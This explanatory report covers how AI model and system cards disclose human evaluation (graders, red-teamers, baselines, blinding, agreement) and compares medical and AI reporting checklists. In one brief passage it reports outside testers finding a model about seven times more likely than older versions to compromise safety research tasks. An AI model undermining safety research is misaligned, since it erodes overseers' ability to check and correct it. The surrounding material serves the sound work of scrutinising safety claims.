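# Reporting Standards for Human Evaluation in AI Model Documentation and Safety Claims

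## Where human judgement enters a model report

A model report, usually called a model card or system card, is the public document that a developer issues with an AI model. It describes what the model can do, how the developer tested it and what risks it carries. Much of the evidence in these reports comes from people. Physicians decide whether medical answers are right, specialists in biological defence try to get dangerous help out of the model, and other people take the same test as the model to provide a comparison for its score. Here, "evaluator" means anyone whose judgement or performance a claim rests on. A figure such as "90% accurate" can be no more reliable than the evaluators' work, and readers can judge that work only if the developer describes it.

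### From model cards to system cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* and presented it at a conference in January 2019. They wanted every released model to come with a one- to two-page record, with nine sections covering everything from the model's version and intended uses to its test data, results and known gaps. They likened it to TRIPOD, a medical guideline for reporting prediction models. They worried that averages could hide failures, as when commercial face-recognition systems did badly on darker-skinned women, so they asked developers to break results down by group.

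People play a small part in the paper's two example cards, where they only labelled data. For a detector of smiles in photographs, annotators sorted celebrity faces by apparent gender and age. For a scorer of "toxic" comments, crowd workers marked comments as toxic or not. Mitchell and colleagues wanted the annotators' identity, instructions, pay and level of agreement recorded in the dataset's documentation, not on the card. That division suits fixed labels that later models reuse, but it suits today's language models less well. They write a new answer to each question, a person or another system has to grade it, and the grades apply to only one model and one round of testing. If the developer leaves the graders out of the model report, they may not be documented anywhere else.

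Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, later built the card into its repositories. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the platform's 500 most-downloaded models. Of these, 498 had a card, but only 376 had safety-specific fields. The safety sections often contained only a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", with no account of how anyone had tested for it.

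At the largest developers, the documents grew longer instead and came to be usually called "system cards". *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, defines a system card as a technical report on how an AI system is developed, evaluated and deployed. The card it analyses dates from June 2026 and runs to 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card*, a review on the forum LessWrong. The accuracy of even a long card still depends on its creators' honesty, a weakness that Mitchell and colleagues admitted at the start.

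### The jobs people do

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, includes nearly every role that people play in evaluating a model. It covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards.

Human judgement first enters when people write the answer key, deciding what counts as a good answer before any model has responded. HealthBench, a public test from OpenAI, consists of 5,000 health conversations and more than 48,000 rubric items written by experts. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each item has a criterion, a positive or negative number of points, and a mark for whether the response met the criterion. One item might add points for advice to call an ambulance, and another might subtract points for a wrong dose.

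On HealthBench, the key is normally applied by another model, called an automated grader. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8, while HealthBench's creators used GPT-4.1. A developer can therefore truthfully advertise "physician-written" criteria even if no physician has read any of its model's answers. The choice of grader also affects the score. *MeditronFO* (2026), which presents a method for building clinical models, compared GPT-4.1 with another automated grader. The second was more lenient on items specific to one conversation and stricter on items shared across many, so no single correction could convert one set of scores into the other. Anthropic reports a length-adjusted HealthBench score of 60% for Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 58.3 for its own model, in a section that does not name a grader. Readers cannot tell how much of the gap between the two scores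 comes from the graders.

Sometimes it is unclear whether people graded at all. For GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional work, Anthropic mentions "blind pairwise comparisons of model outputs" but doesn't say who or what made them.

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. Anthropic had specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence develop catastrophic scenarios with the model. The same specialists then rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insight that few experts could provide), so each person both attacked the model and graded it. Two of the chemistry experts put the model level with a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. With a panel that small, an average would depend heavily on who was on it. Anthropic plotted every rating as its own dot, so readers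 can at least see the split. Red teaming can also be done without people. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's refusals) written by other models.

Crowd workers also do some of the adversarial testing and safety evaluation. Anthropic discusses them in one paragraph, where it commits to fair pay and safe working conditions. The paragraph does not give the number of workers or link them to any particular result.

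A human baseline is the measured performance of a described group of people on the test given to the model. On a multiple-choice virology test with images, experts averaged 0.221 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. Anthropic treats any score at or above the experts' average as notable, so a weaker panel would have lowered the threshold. Anthropic also uses human results to divide BioMysteryBench, a set of problems in biological data analysis, into problems that human experts solved and those they did not. Mythos 5.1 scored 90.3% on the first group and 44.1% on the second.

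An uplift study measures participants' performance. The experimenter compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model, often after randomly assigning them to the two conditions. Anthropic lists uplift trials among its evidence, but one exercise in the card that resembles an uplift study isn't one, because every team had the model. Five biologists with doctorates, paired with specialists in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, and independent experts graded the plans. The exercise compared plant-disease specialists with general microbiologists, and the graders could not reliably tell their work apart. Seven of nine participants thought the task would be impossible without the model, but the exercise did not test this.

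The last use of human judgement is to check automated graders. HealthBench published 60,896 physician grades of model responses on 34 shared criteria, so anyone can run an automated grader on the same responses and measure how well its grades match the physicians'. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written medical summaries, did this with GPT-4.1 and got .707, where 1 would be a perfect match. HealthBench had reported .709.

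Physicians are a less consistent standard than this suggests. When *MeditronFO* scored each physician against the others who had graded the same response, the physicians reached 0.672, slightly below the automated grader's 0.698. Results also depend on which physicians are used. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, used one panel of 90 physicians, 80 of them residents still in training, and another of 45 more senior physicians. Its automated grader scored 0.844 against one panel and 0.808 against the other, and either result could have been reported as "validated against physicians".

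### Accuracy claims and safety claims

An accuracy claim is about how often a model's answers met a standard of correctness, while a safety claim is about how rarely or mildly the model did harm and usually implies that the remaining harm is acceptable.

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) distinguish descriptive claims (the model achieves some percentage on a benchmark) from normative ones (the model is "safe enough"). A claim about safety can be either. "The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts" is descriptive on its own, but it becomes normative once the developer uses it to justify a release, because someone then has to decide what rate is tolerable, which careful grading cannot settle. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that developers who publish such refusal rates typically leave out the instructions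 they gave to raters and the reason for the threshold.

A single answer can support one of the two kinds of claim and not the other. A reply about chest pain may be correct in every sentence and still be dangerous because it never tells the patient to go to hospital. HealthBench's rubric combines correctness and safety in one score. *Does the Citation Matter?* applied 41,180 criteria, of which 12,218 described content to avoid. The study also ran a separate analysis without the criteria on seeking care.

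Safety rates also depend heavily on which cases the developer chose. OpenAI built its main safety tests around conversations in which its existing models were falling short, and it warns that the error rates are not representative of average use. The same model would presumably look much safer on ordinary traffic. Readers can learn very little from an unsafe rate unless the developer explains how it picked the cases.

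Abstention, meaning that the model declines to answer, affects both claims. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor on factual questions, and Anthropic found that it gave more correct answers and more wrong ones.

### A good test and a good report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting checklist for AI evaluations, which lists the facts that a report must state so that readers can judge the study. The standard covers only how well a developer describes a test, so a developer could satisfy every item and still have run a poor test.

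Anthropic's September card openly reports a weak test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that slip past the screening done by companies that make DNA to order. The card warns that the scoring may reject some workable designs and pass others that would never yield a functioning virus. Readers can therefore see why the score is little help in judging the model's danger. Anthropic plans to drop the test.

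OpenAI changed the questions in ProtocolQA, a published test on laboratory protocols, from multiple choice to open-ended to make the test harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such a change can improve a test. But outsiders who know only the published version will misread the new score unless the developer documents the change.

Two corrections show the difference between an error in a test run and an error in its description. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores, 19 days after publishing them, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 first stated that Fable 5 did best on one benchmark at "max effort". Two days later, Anthropic changed this to "high effort" because it had described a sound run incorrectly.

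A developer can also disclose a fact but make it easy to miss. Outside testers found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included the finding in the card, but Simula objects that it did so "quietly beneath a reassuring headline".

Poor reporting is arguably worse than poor testing, because readers can tell a bad test from a good one only if the report describes it in enough detail.

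### An invented health model

Suppose a developer releases a health model and claims in the model report that the model is "90% accurate" and "rarely unsafe". The developer asked the model 1,000 questions, and it answered 800 and declined 200. Physicians graded the responses. The developer discloses nothing else.

The report gives some detail, including that physicians graded the responses, but one of its two claims has no number, and it defines neither "accurate" nor "unsafe". A reader cannot tell whether an unsafe answer is one that could kill a patient or one that omits a routine caution, or whether the 1,000 questions came from ordinary users or from people trying to make the model fail. Readers would also need to know more about how the physicians graded the responses.

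- Who graded? "Physicians" could mean three of the developer's employees or ninety residents at a teaching hospital. They may have been working outside their specialties, and they may have written the answer key themselves. Perhaps they graded only a sample, to check an automated grader that did the rest.
- What did they know? Physicians who knew that the answers came from their client's new model might have been kinder to it, and physicians who knew that a machine wrote them might have been harsher. Keeping such facts from graders is called blinding, and the developer does not mention it.
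- What was left out? The 90% could refer to the 800 answers or to all 1,000 questions. The 200 that the model declined may have been the hardest or the most dangerous, and a refusal could count as safe, as a failure or as nothing at all. Some questions may have gone missing before the count began. Real tests raise the same problem. Outside testers could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to a weaker model, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. For one test of Fable 5.1, Anthropic does give the count: of 324 trials, a fallback model partly or fully completed 11 after a safety refusal, and four that the safeguards cut off went down as failures.
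- Did they agree? Perhaps one physician read each answer, in which case nobody knows. If two read it and only one called it unsafe, some rule turned their two grades into one, and a rule that needs both physicians to object will produce a much lower unsafe rate than a rule that needs only one.

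## What medical reporting checklists require

Since the 1990s, medical researchers have used reporting checklists to answer the same questions about their own studies. The best known is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), which covers randomised trials, experiments that assign patients to treatments by chance. Its current version opens by quoting the statistician Douglas Altman, who wrote that readers "should not have to infer what was probably done".

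### How medicine makes a checklist

*CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) traces the checklist to two separate proposals from 1994. These led to the first CONSORT in 1996, which was revised in 2001, 2010 and 2025. The current version has 30 items and a diagram that tracks participants through the trial.

For the latest revision, the organisers first searched the literature for criticism of the 2010 version and for evidence about what biases a trial. They used the findings to list possible changes, which experts rated over several rounds in a Delphi survey. The first round had 317 participants and the third had 290. Thirty invited experts then discussed the results at a two-day online meeting in March 2023, and a smaller group settled the wording. Journals then endorse the checklist and tell their authors to follow it.

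This process produces informed agreement, which is weaker than proof that each item matters. The meeting had no fixed threshold for consensus, and its polls were only advisory. Of the 317 survey participants, 198 were statisticians, methodologists or epidemiologists, and 17 were patient representatives.

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the companion paper that gives the reason for each checklist item, and it warns against using CONSORT to score a trial's quality. A trial that blinded no one can satisfy the first blinding item by reporting that no one was blinded.

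### Who judged, and what they knew

CONSORT requires researchers to report whether patients, carers, outcome assessors and data analysts were each blinded, because the usual label, "double blind", has no settled meaning. When researchers surveyed the people who ran 200 trials described that way, they found 18 different combinations of blinded groups. About one trial in five had not blinded patients, carers or data collectors. A second item requires researchers to describe how they maintained blinding, for instance with placebo tablets of the same colour and smell as the drug. Most comparisons link missing blinding to exaggerated treatment effects, though some have found no link.

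Hopewell and colleagues ask researchers to report who assessed harms, who graded their severity and whether those people knew which treatment the patient had received. Trial reports often omit such details. Of 184 drug trials in four leading journals, 28% gave no detail on how they collected data on harms, and 89% did not report who decided whether the drug had caused them. The guideline uses the word "harms" rather than "safety" because it better reflects the negative effects of a treatment. The "rarely unsafe" claim for the invented health model lacks the same details about how harms were assessed.

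STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy) is closer to grading AI answers. It covers studies that compare a medical test with a reference standard, the best available way to establish whether a patient has the disease. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma et al., 2015) requires studies to report whether the people applying the reference standard had already seen the test result. A pathologist who knows that a scan suggested cancer may look harder for it.

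In an evaluation of an AI model, the physicians' verdict corresponds to the reference standard. The analogy works well when physicians write the answer key before the model responds. It works less well when they grade free text, because they have to read the model's answer to grade it, and the developer can hide only where the answer came from.

STARD also requires researchers to report how they handled unclear results and missing data. A scan that gives no clear reading for many patients can look far more accurate if the researchers leave those patients out.

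*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025), published in September 2025, extends STARD to AI. The guideline drew on a Delphi process with more than 240 participants and has 18 new or modified items. The checklist has entries for who labelled the data, their experience and background, and whether the researchers stored the AI's outputs so that others can audit them. In one completed copy, the researchers gave no page reference for nine entries, including sample size, registration, funding and stored outputs. The checklist did not make them supply the information, but readers can quickly find the gaps.

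GRRAS (Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies), a 15-item checklist that eight experts published in 2011, deals with the raters. *Handheld Dynamometer for Hamstring Strength Test Using Two Different Hand Placements/Methods* reprints most of the checklist. Its items cover the number of raters, their training and experience, what they knew, whether they worked independently and how closely they agreed.

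One item requires a report to state which population the raters represent, which a phrase like "physicians graded the answers" leaves unclear. Gerke, Möller and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)*, explain why researchers have to decide this early. A study needs to measure only its own raters if they are the only people who will ever do the job. If they represent a whole profession, the analysis has to treat them as a sample from it, which usually takes more data.

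Gerke and colleagues also describe a student who asked them for help after collecting all the data. Two raters had examined 2,625 stains on slices of coronary artery, and a third had assessed the same places once each with a different imaging method. The third rater's results differed systematically from the others'. Because only the third rater had used the second method, the effect of the rater could not be separated from the effect of the method. As far as Gerke and colleagues know, the agreement analysis was never published.

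The table sets out the main items on human judgement. STARD-AI keeps the STARD items under new numbers.

| What the report must state | Checklist and item | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The definition of each outcome and how the researchers totalled it | CONSORT 14 | Others can use the same measure, and readers can spot a late change |
| How the researchers defined and assessed harms, including who assessed them | CONSORT 15 | The assessors' judgement affects the harm rate |
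| Who was blinded, and how | CONSORT 20a, 20b | "Double blind" is ambiguous, and knowledge of the treatment can sway subjective judgements |
| What the assessors of the reference standard knew | STARD 13b, STARD-AI 17b | The test result can influence their verdict |
| Who labelled the data, with experience and background | STARD-AI 12 | Errors in the labels become errors in the AI's score |
| The treatment of unclear results | STARD 15, STARD-AI 19 | Leaving out hard cases can raise accuracy |
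| Who is in each analysis, and the treatment of missing data | CONSORT 21b, 21c; STARD 16 | A percentage means little without its denominator |
| The planned number of cases or raters, and the reason for it | CONSORT 16a; STARD 18; GRRAS 6 | Small numbers give imprecise results |
| The population that the raters stand for, and their training | GRRAS 4, 12 | Specialists' ratings may not match those of ordinary practitioners |
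| Whether the raters worked independently | GRRAS 9 | Raters who confer will tend to agree |
| The level of agreement, with its uncertainty | GRRAS 13 | A single rating can hide a disagreement |

### Guidelines for language models

These checklists are mostly designed for results that fit into categories, such as disease or no disease. But a language model writes prose, and two competent physicians can reasonably disagree about whether a paragraph of advice is good. In *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) adapted TRIPOD, the medical guideline that Mitchell and colleagues compared their model card to. Their version has 19 main items and 50 subitems, and they plan to update it regularly.

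Under item 7d of TRIPOD-LLM, researchers whose scoring "requires subjective interpretation" must describe the assessors' qualifications and relevant demographics, the instructions they received and how far they agreed. If people labelled data, the report should also give the labellers' number and background, and the share of cases that more than one person labelled. That share matters because a high agreement score may be based on a small part of the data. Under another item, researchers should report, where applicable, how well an automated measure tracks human judgement. No item covers blinding, so a health study could follow the whole list without mentioning that its physicians knew which answers came from the AI.

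Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare*, argued that earlier AI guidelines, including STARD-AI, did not specifically address human evaluation of language models. They reviewed 142 studies and sorted what evaluators had measured into 17 dimensions under five principles, whose initials spell the framework's name, QUEST: the quality of the information, the model's understanding of the question and its reasoning, its style of expression, the safety of the answer, and users' trust in it. The published version divides the work into planning, implementation and adjudication, and scoring and review. QUEST is more a guide to running an evaluation than a disclosure checklist, but it gives developers more precise terms than "good" or "safe". Tam and colleagues expected human assessment to remain the gold standard in the near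 future and called the use of language models as graders problematic. AI developers have since moved toward automated grading, as on HealthBench.

*Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026) introduced REFINE, the newest of the three guidelines, in February. It has 44 items in six sections, one of which covers how researchers evaluated the outputs. Much of the rest concerns the model: its exact version, the prompts, the random variation between answers and the risk that its training data included the test questions. Authors mark each item yes, partial, no or not applicable.

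REFINE used a stricter voting rule than CONSORT did. An item stayed only if at least 75% of the 54 panellists wanted to keep it, with or without changes. All 39 draft items passed the first round and all 13 items in the second round passed too, so the threshold did little to separate essential items from merely desirable ones. The panel did improve the wording and add items. Imaging specialists dominated the panel, and nobody outside it had formally tried out the checklist before release.

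### Whether checklists improve reporting

The broadest evidence comes from a review by Cochrane, an organisation that synthesises medical research. The review combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials and compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that did not. Trials in the endorsing journals reported 25 of 27 checklist items more completely. Hopewell and colleagues caution that this cannot prove endorsement caused the difference. Journals that endorse CONSORT may also have stricter editors, or attract teams that would have written better reports anyway. The count of 25 also does not show how large the differences were.

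In studies that measured the change, reporting often improved only slightly after a checklist was published. After the first STARD list came out in 2003, diagnostic accuracy studies reported an average of 1.4 more items (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.2). Bossuyt and colleagues, who wrote the list, call the improvement modest and conclude that a list alone is not enough. In *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines*, reviewers checked 74 studies of bedside ultrasound against the updated list. The studies reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items, and only five cited STARD in their methods. The reviewers agreed only moderately on whether a study had met an item, which suggests that some items are open to interpretation.

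Progress on trials has been slow too. In an evaluation of more than 176,000 trials, the share that described how they kept the next treatment assignment secret from the staff enrolling patients rose from 5.1% in 1966–90 to 19.3% in 2010–18. In leading anaesthesiology journals, the share of trials stating the blinding status of patients, carers and data collectors rose from 10% to 26% over the period covered by one review.

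Making a checklist compulsory may help more. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* compared articles in the journal *Radiology* from 2015 with articles from 2019, when authors had to use STARD. The share that explained how patients entered the study (consecutively, at random or by convenience) rose from 56% to 93%. The share that stated objectives and hypotheses rose from 31% to 59%. Other items changed little. For example, the share that reported where and when the researchers found the patients rose from 56% to 63%. The comparison covers only 39 articles from 2015 and 27 from 2019, all in one journal, and other changes over those four years could explain part of the gain.

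Some trials concealed assignments properly, according to their protocols, but did not describe the method in their reports. A gap in a report therefore does not always mean the study was careless.

### How recent health studies comply

Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies in which people judged a model's answers. Twenty-two studies had panels of one or two members, and another 25 had panels of three to five. In 51 studies, every evaluator was a clinician from the same specialty. Three studies left the make-up of the panel unclear.

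Definitions were a bigger problem. Five studies did not define the qualities they scored, and others used the same word for different qualities. "Usefulness" meant relevance in one study and completeness or clarity in others. In some studies, clinicians judged whether answers were empathetic or easy to understand, though patients might be better judges of both. The limitation the studies reported most often was their evaluators' subjectivity.

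*Assessing the information quality of AI-generated patient educational materials for diabetes* (Song, Makhdzir and colleagues, 2026), a narrower review, examined blinding and agreement among evaluators in 24 studies. Six studies reported that evaluators did not know which source or model had produced the text, and four reported partial blinding. The review groups the other 14 together as either not blinding or not mentioning it. Ten studies gave a numerical measure of agreement, five only described a process such as discussion until consensus, and nine reported neither or said that agreement did not apply.

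In Song and colleagues' study-by-study table, only three of the 24 studies combine full blinding with a numerical agreement statistic. One of the six fully blinded studies did not make clear what kind of people its evaluators were.

These numbers probably make the field's reporting look better than it is, because Song and colleagues included only peer-reviewed studies that described their model, their prompts or questions, and their scoring method. On the other hand, 38 of the 71 studies in the broader review came out in 2023 or 2024, before TRIPOD-LLM, so they could not have followed it. But GRRAS had included items on raters and agreement since 2011.

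### What does not carry over to AI developers

Medical checklists depend on journals for much of their enforcement. An editor can send back a paper that doesn't state who was blinded, and researchers comply because they need to publish. AI developers publish their own model reports, usually alongside the product, and no editor can delay either. Checklists seem to achieve little even when journals enforce them, so a purely voluntary one for developers would probably achieve less.

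AI developers also do not customarily register an evaluation before they run it. Under CONSORT, a trial report should give the trial's entry in a public registry and say where to find its protocol and analysis plan, both of which should set out the main outcomes in advance. Comparisons of these records with published papers have found important discrepancies, often in favour of statistically significant results. Readers can detect these changes only because the original plan is on record. The developer of the invented health model could have narrowed its definition of "unsafe" after seeing the grades, and outsiders would have no earlier version to compare it with. Even TRIPOD-LLM's registration item applies only to models tested in healthcare settings, so it would not cover a developer's in-house test.

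A drug also stays the same while a trial runs. In one trial that Hopewell and colleagues present as an example, the researchers checked the contents of a 500 mg niacin tablet in a laboratory, and anyone repeating the trial can look for the same tablet. A model can change between the test and the release, or a week after the release, and keep the same name. The REFINE checklist warns that models with similar names can differ considerably because of access settings, compression, added tools or safety layers. TRIPOD-LLM therefore asks for the model's version and, for closed models, the date the researchers ran it. These details identify the version the physicians graded, but the public may be using a different one by the time the report appears. If so, the developer has to repeat the grading or explain why the old grades still apply.

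## Reporting checklists written for AI evaluations

AI researchers have written reporting checklists of their own. The older ones come from natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, where people were judging machine-written text long before chatbots became popular. The newer ones are for developers and auditors of large AI models, and most include little about human graders.

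### Forms for research papers

The Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS) is a form for recording the details of any single NLP experiment that uses human evaluation. Shimorina and Belz launched it in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021). It records information that papers often leave out. According to *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025), NLP papers commonly give the number of evaluators and the qualities they scored, then go straight to tables of average ratings.

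HEDS has five parts, which cover the source documents, the systems under test, the sample and the evaluators, the qualities scored, and ethics. Version 2.0 had one broad question about the kind of evaluators. Version 3.0 has four: whether they are experts in the subject, whether they were paid, whether the researchers already knew them, and whether any of the researchers were evaluators. Describing the invented health model's evaluators as "physicians" answers only the first of these questions.

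The form also has questions on statistical power, the chance that a study of a given size will detect a real difference. Researchers enter the method, the result and a link to the code. They then report two kinds of agreement: how far different evaluators agreed with each other, and how consistently each evaluator graded the same item when judging it again. The second kind is useful because comparing physicians with each other may not reveal that one of them contradicts their own earlier grades.

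Researchers fill in the fourth part once for each quality they scored. They enter the name they used with evaluators and match it to a standard list, because two studies can use the same word for different things, as the health studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed did with "usefulness".

Belz and Thomson would like researchers to complete the form before the experiment and register it publicly. After that, researchers should change an answer only if forced to, for example because an evaluator drops out. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) also recommends HEDS for this purpose and selects 20 of its questions. None of the 20 mentions blinding or undecided cases. However, the answer to a question about what evaluators see would reveal whether the screen named the model, and the answer to one about how researchers process the responses could reveal that they had dropped some.

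The drawback of HEDS is its length. Belz and Thomson concede that filling it in takes real effort, especially the first time. Its heaviest users so far have been researchers who repeat earlier experiments and need to know exactly what the original team did.

The ACL Responsible NLP Checklist is shorter and far more widely used, because authors complete it when they submit papers to the field's main conferences. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs those conferences, introduced it in 2022. Its questions about people cover their instructions, recruitment, pay, consent and basic demographics, as well as ethics board approval. Most of these questions concern whether the evaluators were treated fairly. An author could answer all of them without revealing whether the evaluators knew the subject, which system they thought they were grading, or how often they disagreed.

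### Audit Cards and Evaluation Cards

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that reports on AI audits should include more about the auditors. Its template has six headings: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Under each heading, auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

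The first heading covers the auditors' expertise and background, including their record of earlier evaluations. A team worried about privacy can report this anonymously for the group as a whole. "Integrity" covers how the auditors were chosen and who paid them. Staufer and colleagues refer readers to the guidance for each type of test for details of grading, so the card does not specify what to report about blinding or agreement between graders.

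They also scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports came from developers, government institutes and independent evaluators. The average score was 0.75 for who the auditors were and 0.15 for integrity. Twelve reports gave the auditors' expertise, but only three gave their background.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents software, rather than another form to fill in, that gathers published test results and shows readers what is missing. The underlying framework draws on 730 recommendations from 52 papers and covers an evaluation from design to publication. Each card has four signals: whether outsiders could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether the score can be compared with others.

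The platform covers 5,816 models and more than 100,000 results. About 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside party had published results. The outside parties supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

But these settings are things like temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The framework has item groups for "human subjects" and for "scoring and validation", but none for graders. Reuel and colleagues also limited the cards to facts that are likely to appear in published documents, because they feared that people would not adopt a more demanding system. That limit is sensible, but it means the software will probably not flag the omission if developers never write about blinding.

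*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a separate proposal with a confusingly similar name, acknowledges that repeating a human evaluation requires the evaluators' instructions and the criteria they applied, but its template has no field for either. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), is a little better on this point. It recommends disclosing the rubric given to human evaluators, how far people checked any automated scoring, and the evaluator's ties to the developer.

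### STREAM

STREAM covers human graders in more detail than the other newer checklists. It began as a co-author's list for analysing reports on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. Three lead authors extended that list independently, then merged their drafts. They revised the result after comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people then used a near-final version to score two recent model reports, and the team reworded items after their feedback.

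The checklist has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat the test addresses, how the developer built and graded the test, how it elicited the model's performance, the model's results, the comparison with people, and the conclusions. A report gets one point for each criterion it fully meets, half a point for each it partly meets, and nothing otherwise. The information has to be in the model report itself, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's own paper.

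STREAM's first version covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks) about chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues think many of the criteria would suit other subjects, such as cybersecurity, but warn that the list is not sufficient for red teaming or uplift studies. STREAM allows developers to withhold hazardous details if an independent body confirms that it has seen them.

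Three of the criteria apply when people grade answers that are not multiple choice.

| Criterion | Minimum, for half a point | Also needed for the full point |
|---|---|---|
| The graders | Their specific qualifications and any institutional affiliation | How many there were and how the developer recruited them, plus any training |
| The grading process | The content of the instructions and rubric, and whether grading was blind | The number of independent graders per item, and how the developer settled disagreements |
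| Agreement | Whether agreement was high | A suitable statistic, or a statement that none is suitable with a description of the disagreements; any disagreement that matters for the conclusions |

The invented health model is outside STREAM's scope, but the three criteria fit it well. "Physicians graded the responses" would get no points because it omits the graders' affiliation, their instructions, whether they were blinded and how well they agreed. The developer might add: "The graders were cardiologists on our staff. They marked each answer as correct or incorrect against a written key, they knew which model had produced it, and agreement was high." The report would then get 1.5 points out of 3, and readers would learn that the graders were employees who knew they were grading their own company's model.

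The half point for agreement is too generous, though, because "high" is undefined and a developer can call almost any level high. The developer also has to say whether blinding was used, but not what was hidden from the graders. In McCaslin and colleagues' own, more informative example, the graders did not know whether a person or a model had written each answer.

In the same example, each question had three graders, who disagreed on 23% of the questions. They discussed each of these questions for 15 minutes and either reached consensus or dropped it, which removed 7% of the responses from the analysis. A developer could omit the 7% figure and still get the full point, because the criterion covers the procedure and not the number of cases it removed.

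Another criterion requires developers to explain how they handled questions whose correct answer was in dispute, but none of the 28 criteria deals specifically with questions the model refused to answer. For full marks, a developer should flag any scoring detail that readers wouldn't expect and that could affect the result. This would often include how refusals were treated, but developers have to recognize that themselves.

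If a model does the grading, STREAM has three parallel criteria, covering which model it was, how it graded, and whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts or another automated grader. A developer that made no comparison can still get full credit on the third by briefly explaining why.

### What each checklist leaves out

The table compares the five main checklists on four facts readers need about human graders. "Abstentions" includes both questions the model declined and answers the grader could not judge.

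| Checklist | Qualifications | Blinding | Abstentions | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEDS 3.0 | Expertise, training and background, with pay and ties to the researchers | Indirectly, through what evaluators see | Indirectly, through how researchers process responses | Method and score, between evaluators and for the same evaluator |
| ACL checklist | Recruitment and demographics, but not expertise | Missing | Missing | Missing |
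| Audit Cards | Auditors' expertise and background | Left to other guidance | Left to other guidance | Left to other guidance |
| STREAM | Qualifications, affiliation, number and recruitment | Whether grading was blind | Disputed questions, but no item on refusals | A statistic or a description |
| Evaluation Cards | No item group | No item group | No item group | No item group |

STREAM is the only checklist with an explicit requirement on blinding, and no checklist deals properly with abstentions. HEDS covers personal ties between evaluators and researchers better than STREAM does. To describe the health model's physicians fully, a developer would need STREAM's three criteria, HEDS's questions about pay and acquaintance, and STARD's item on unclear results.

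### An audit of 284 papers

Two large audits from 2026 show what NLP researchers report. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined papers in which people judged long AI-written answers, a task close to what graders do for a model report. They started with 9,172 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 and used keywords and language models to find 1,891 that seemed relevant. Coders then read a sample of 356 from 2024 and 2025 and found that 284 met the study's criteria.

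The coders checked each paper against 20 criteria and gave credit for any information at all on a criterion. Mei and colleagues expected most studies to have reason to report 15 or 16 criteria. The median paper reported 7, only five papers reported more than 13, and none reported all 20.

Nearly every paper (98%) named the qualities that people judged, and 85% gave the number of items judged. Only about half included the evaluators' guidelines, and 29% mentioned pay. Among papers with more than one annotator (a person who labels or grades text), 51% gave a figure for agreement between them. About 30% of all papers described how the researchers resolved disagreements.

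None of the papers used a power analysis to choose its sample size. Samples ranged from 10 to 23,040 items, with a median of 170, and the most common number of annotators was three. Mei and colleagues found no consistent reasoning behind these choices, and using three annotators may just be a habit.

About half of the papers also used a language model as a grader, and researchers increasingly check such graders against human grades. Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting among the papers that did this, even though a poorly described human panel is a weak standard for checking a language model's grades.

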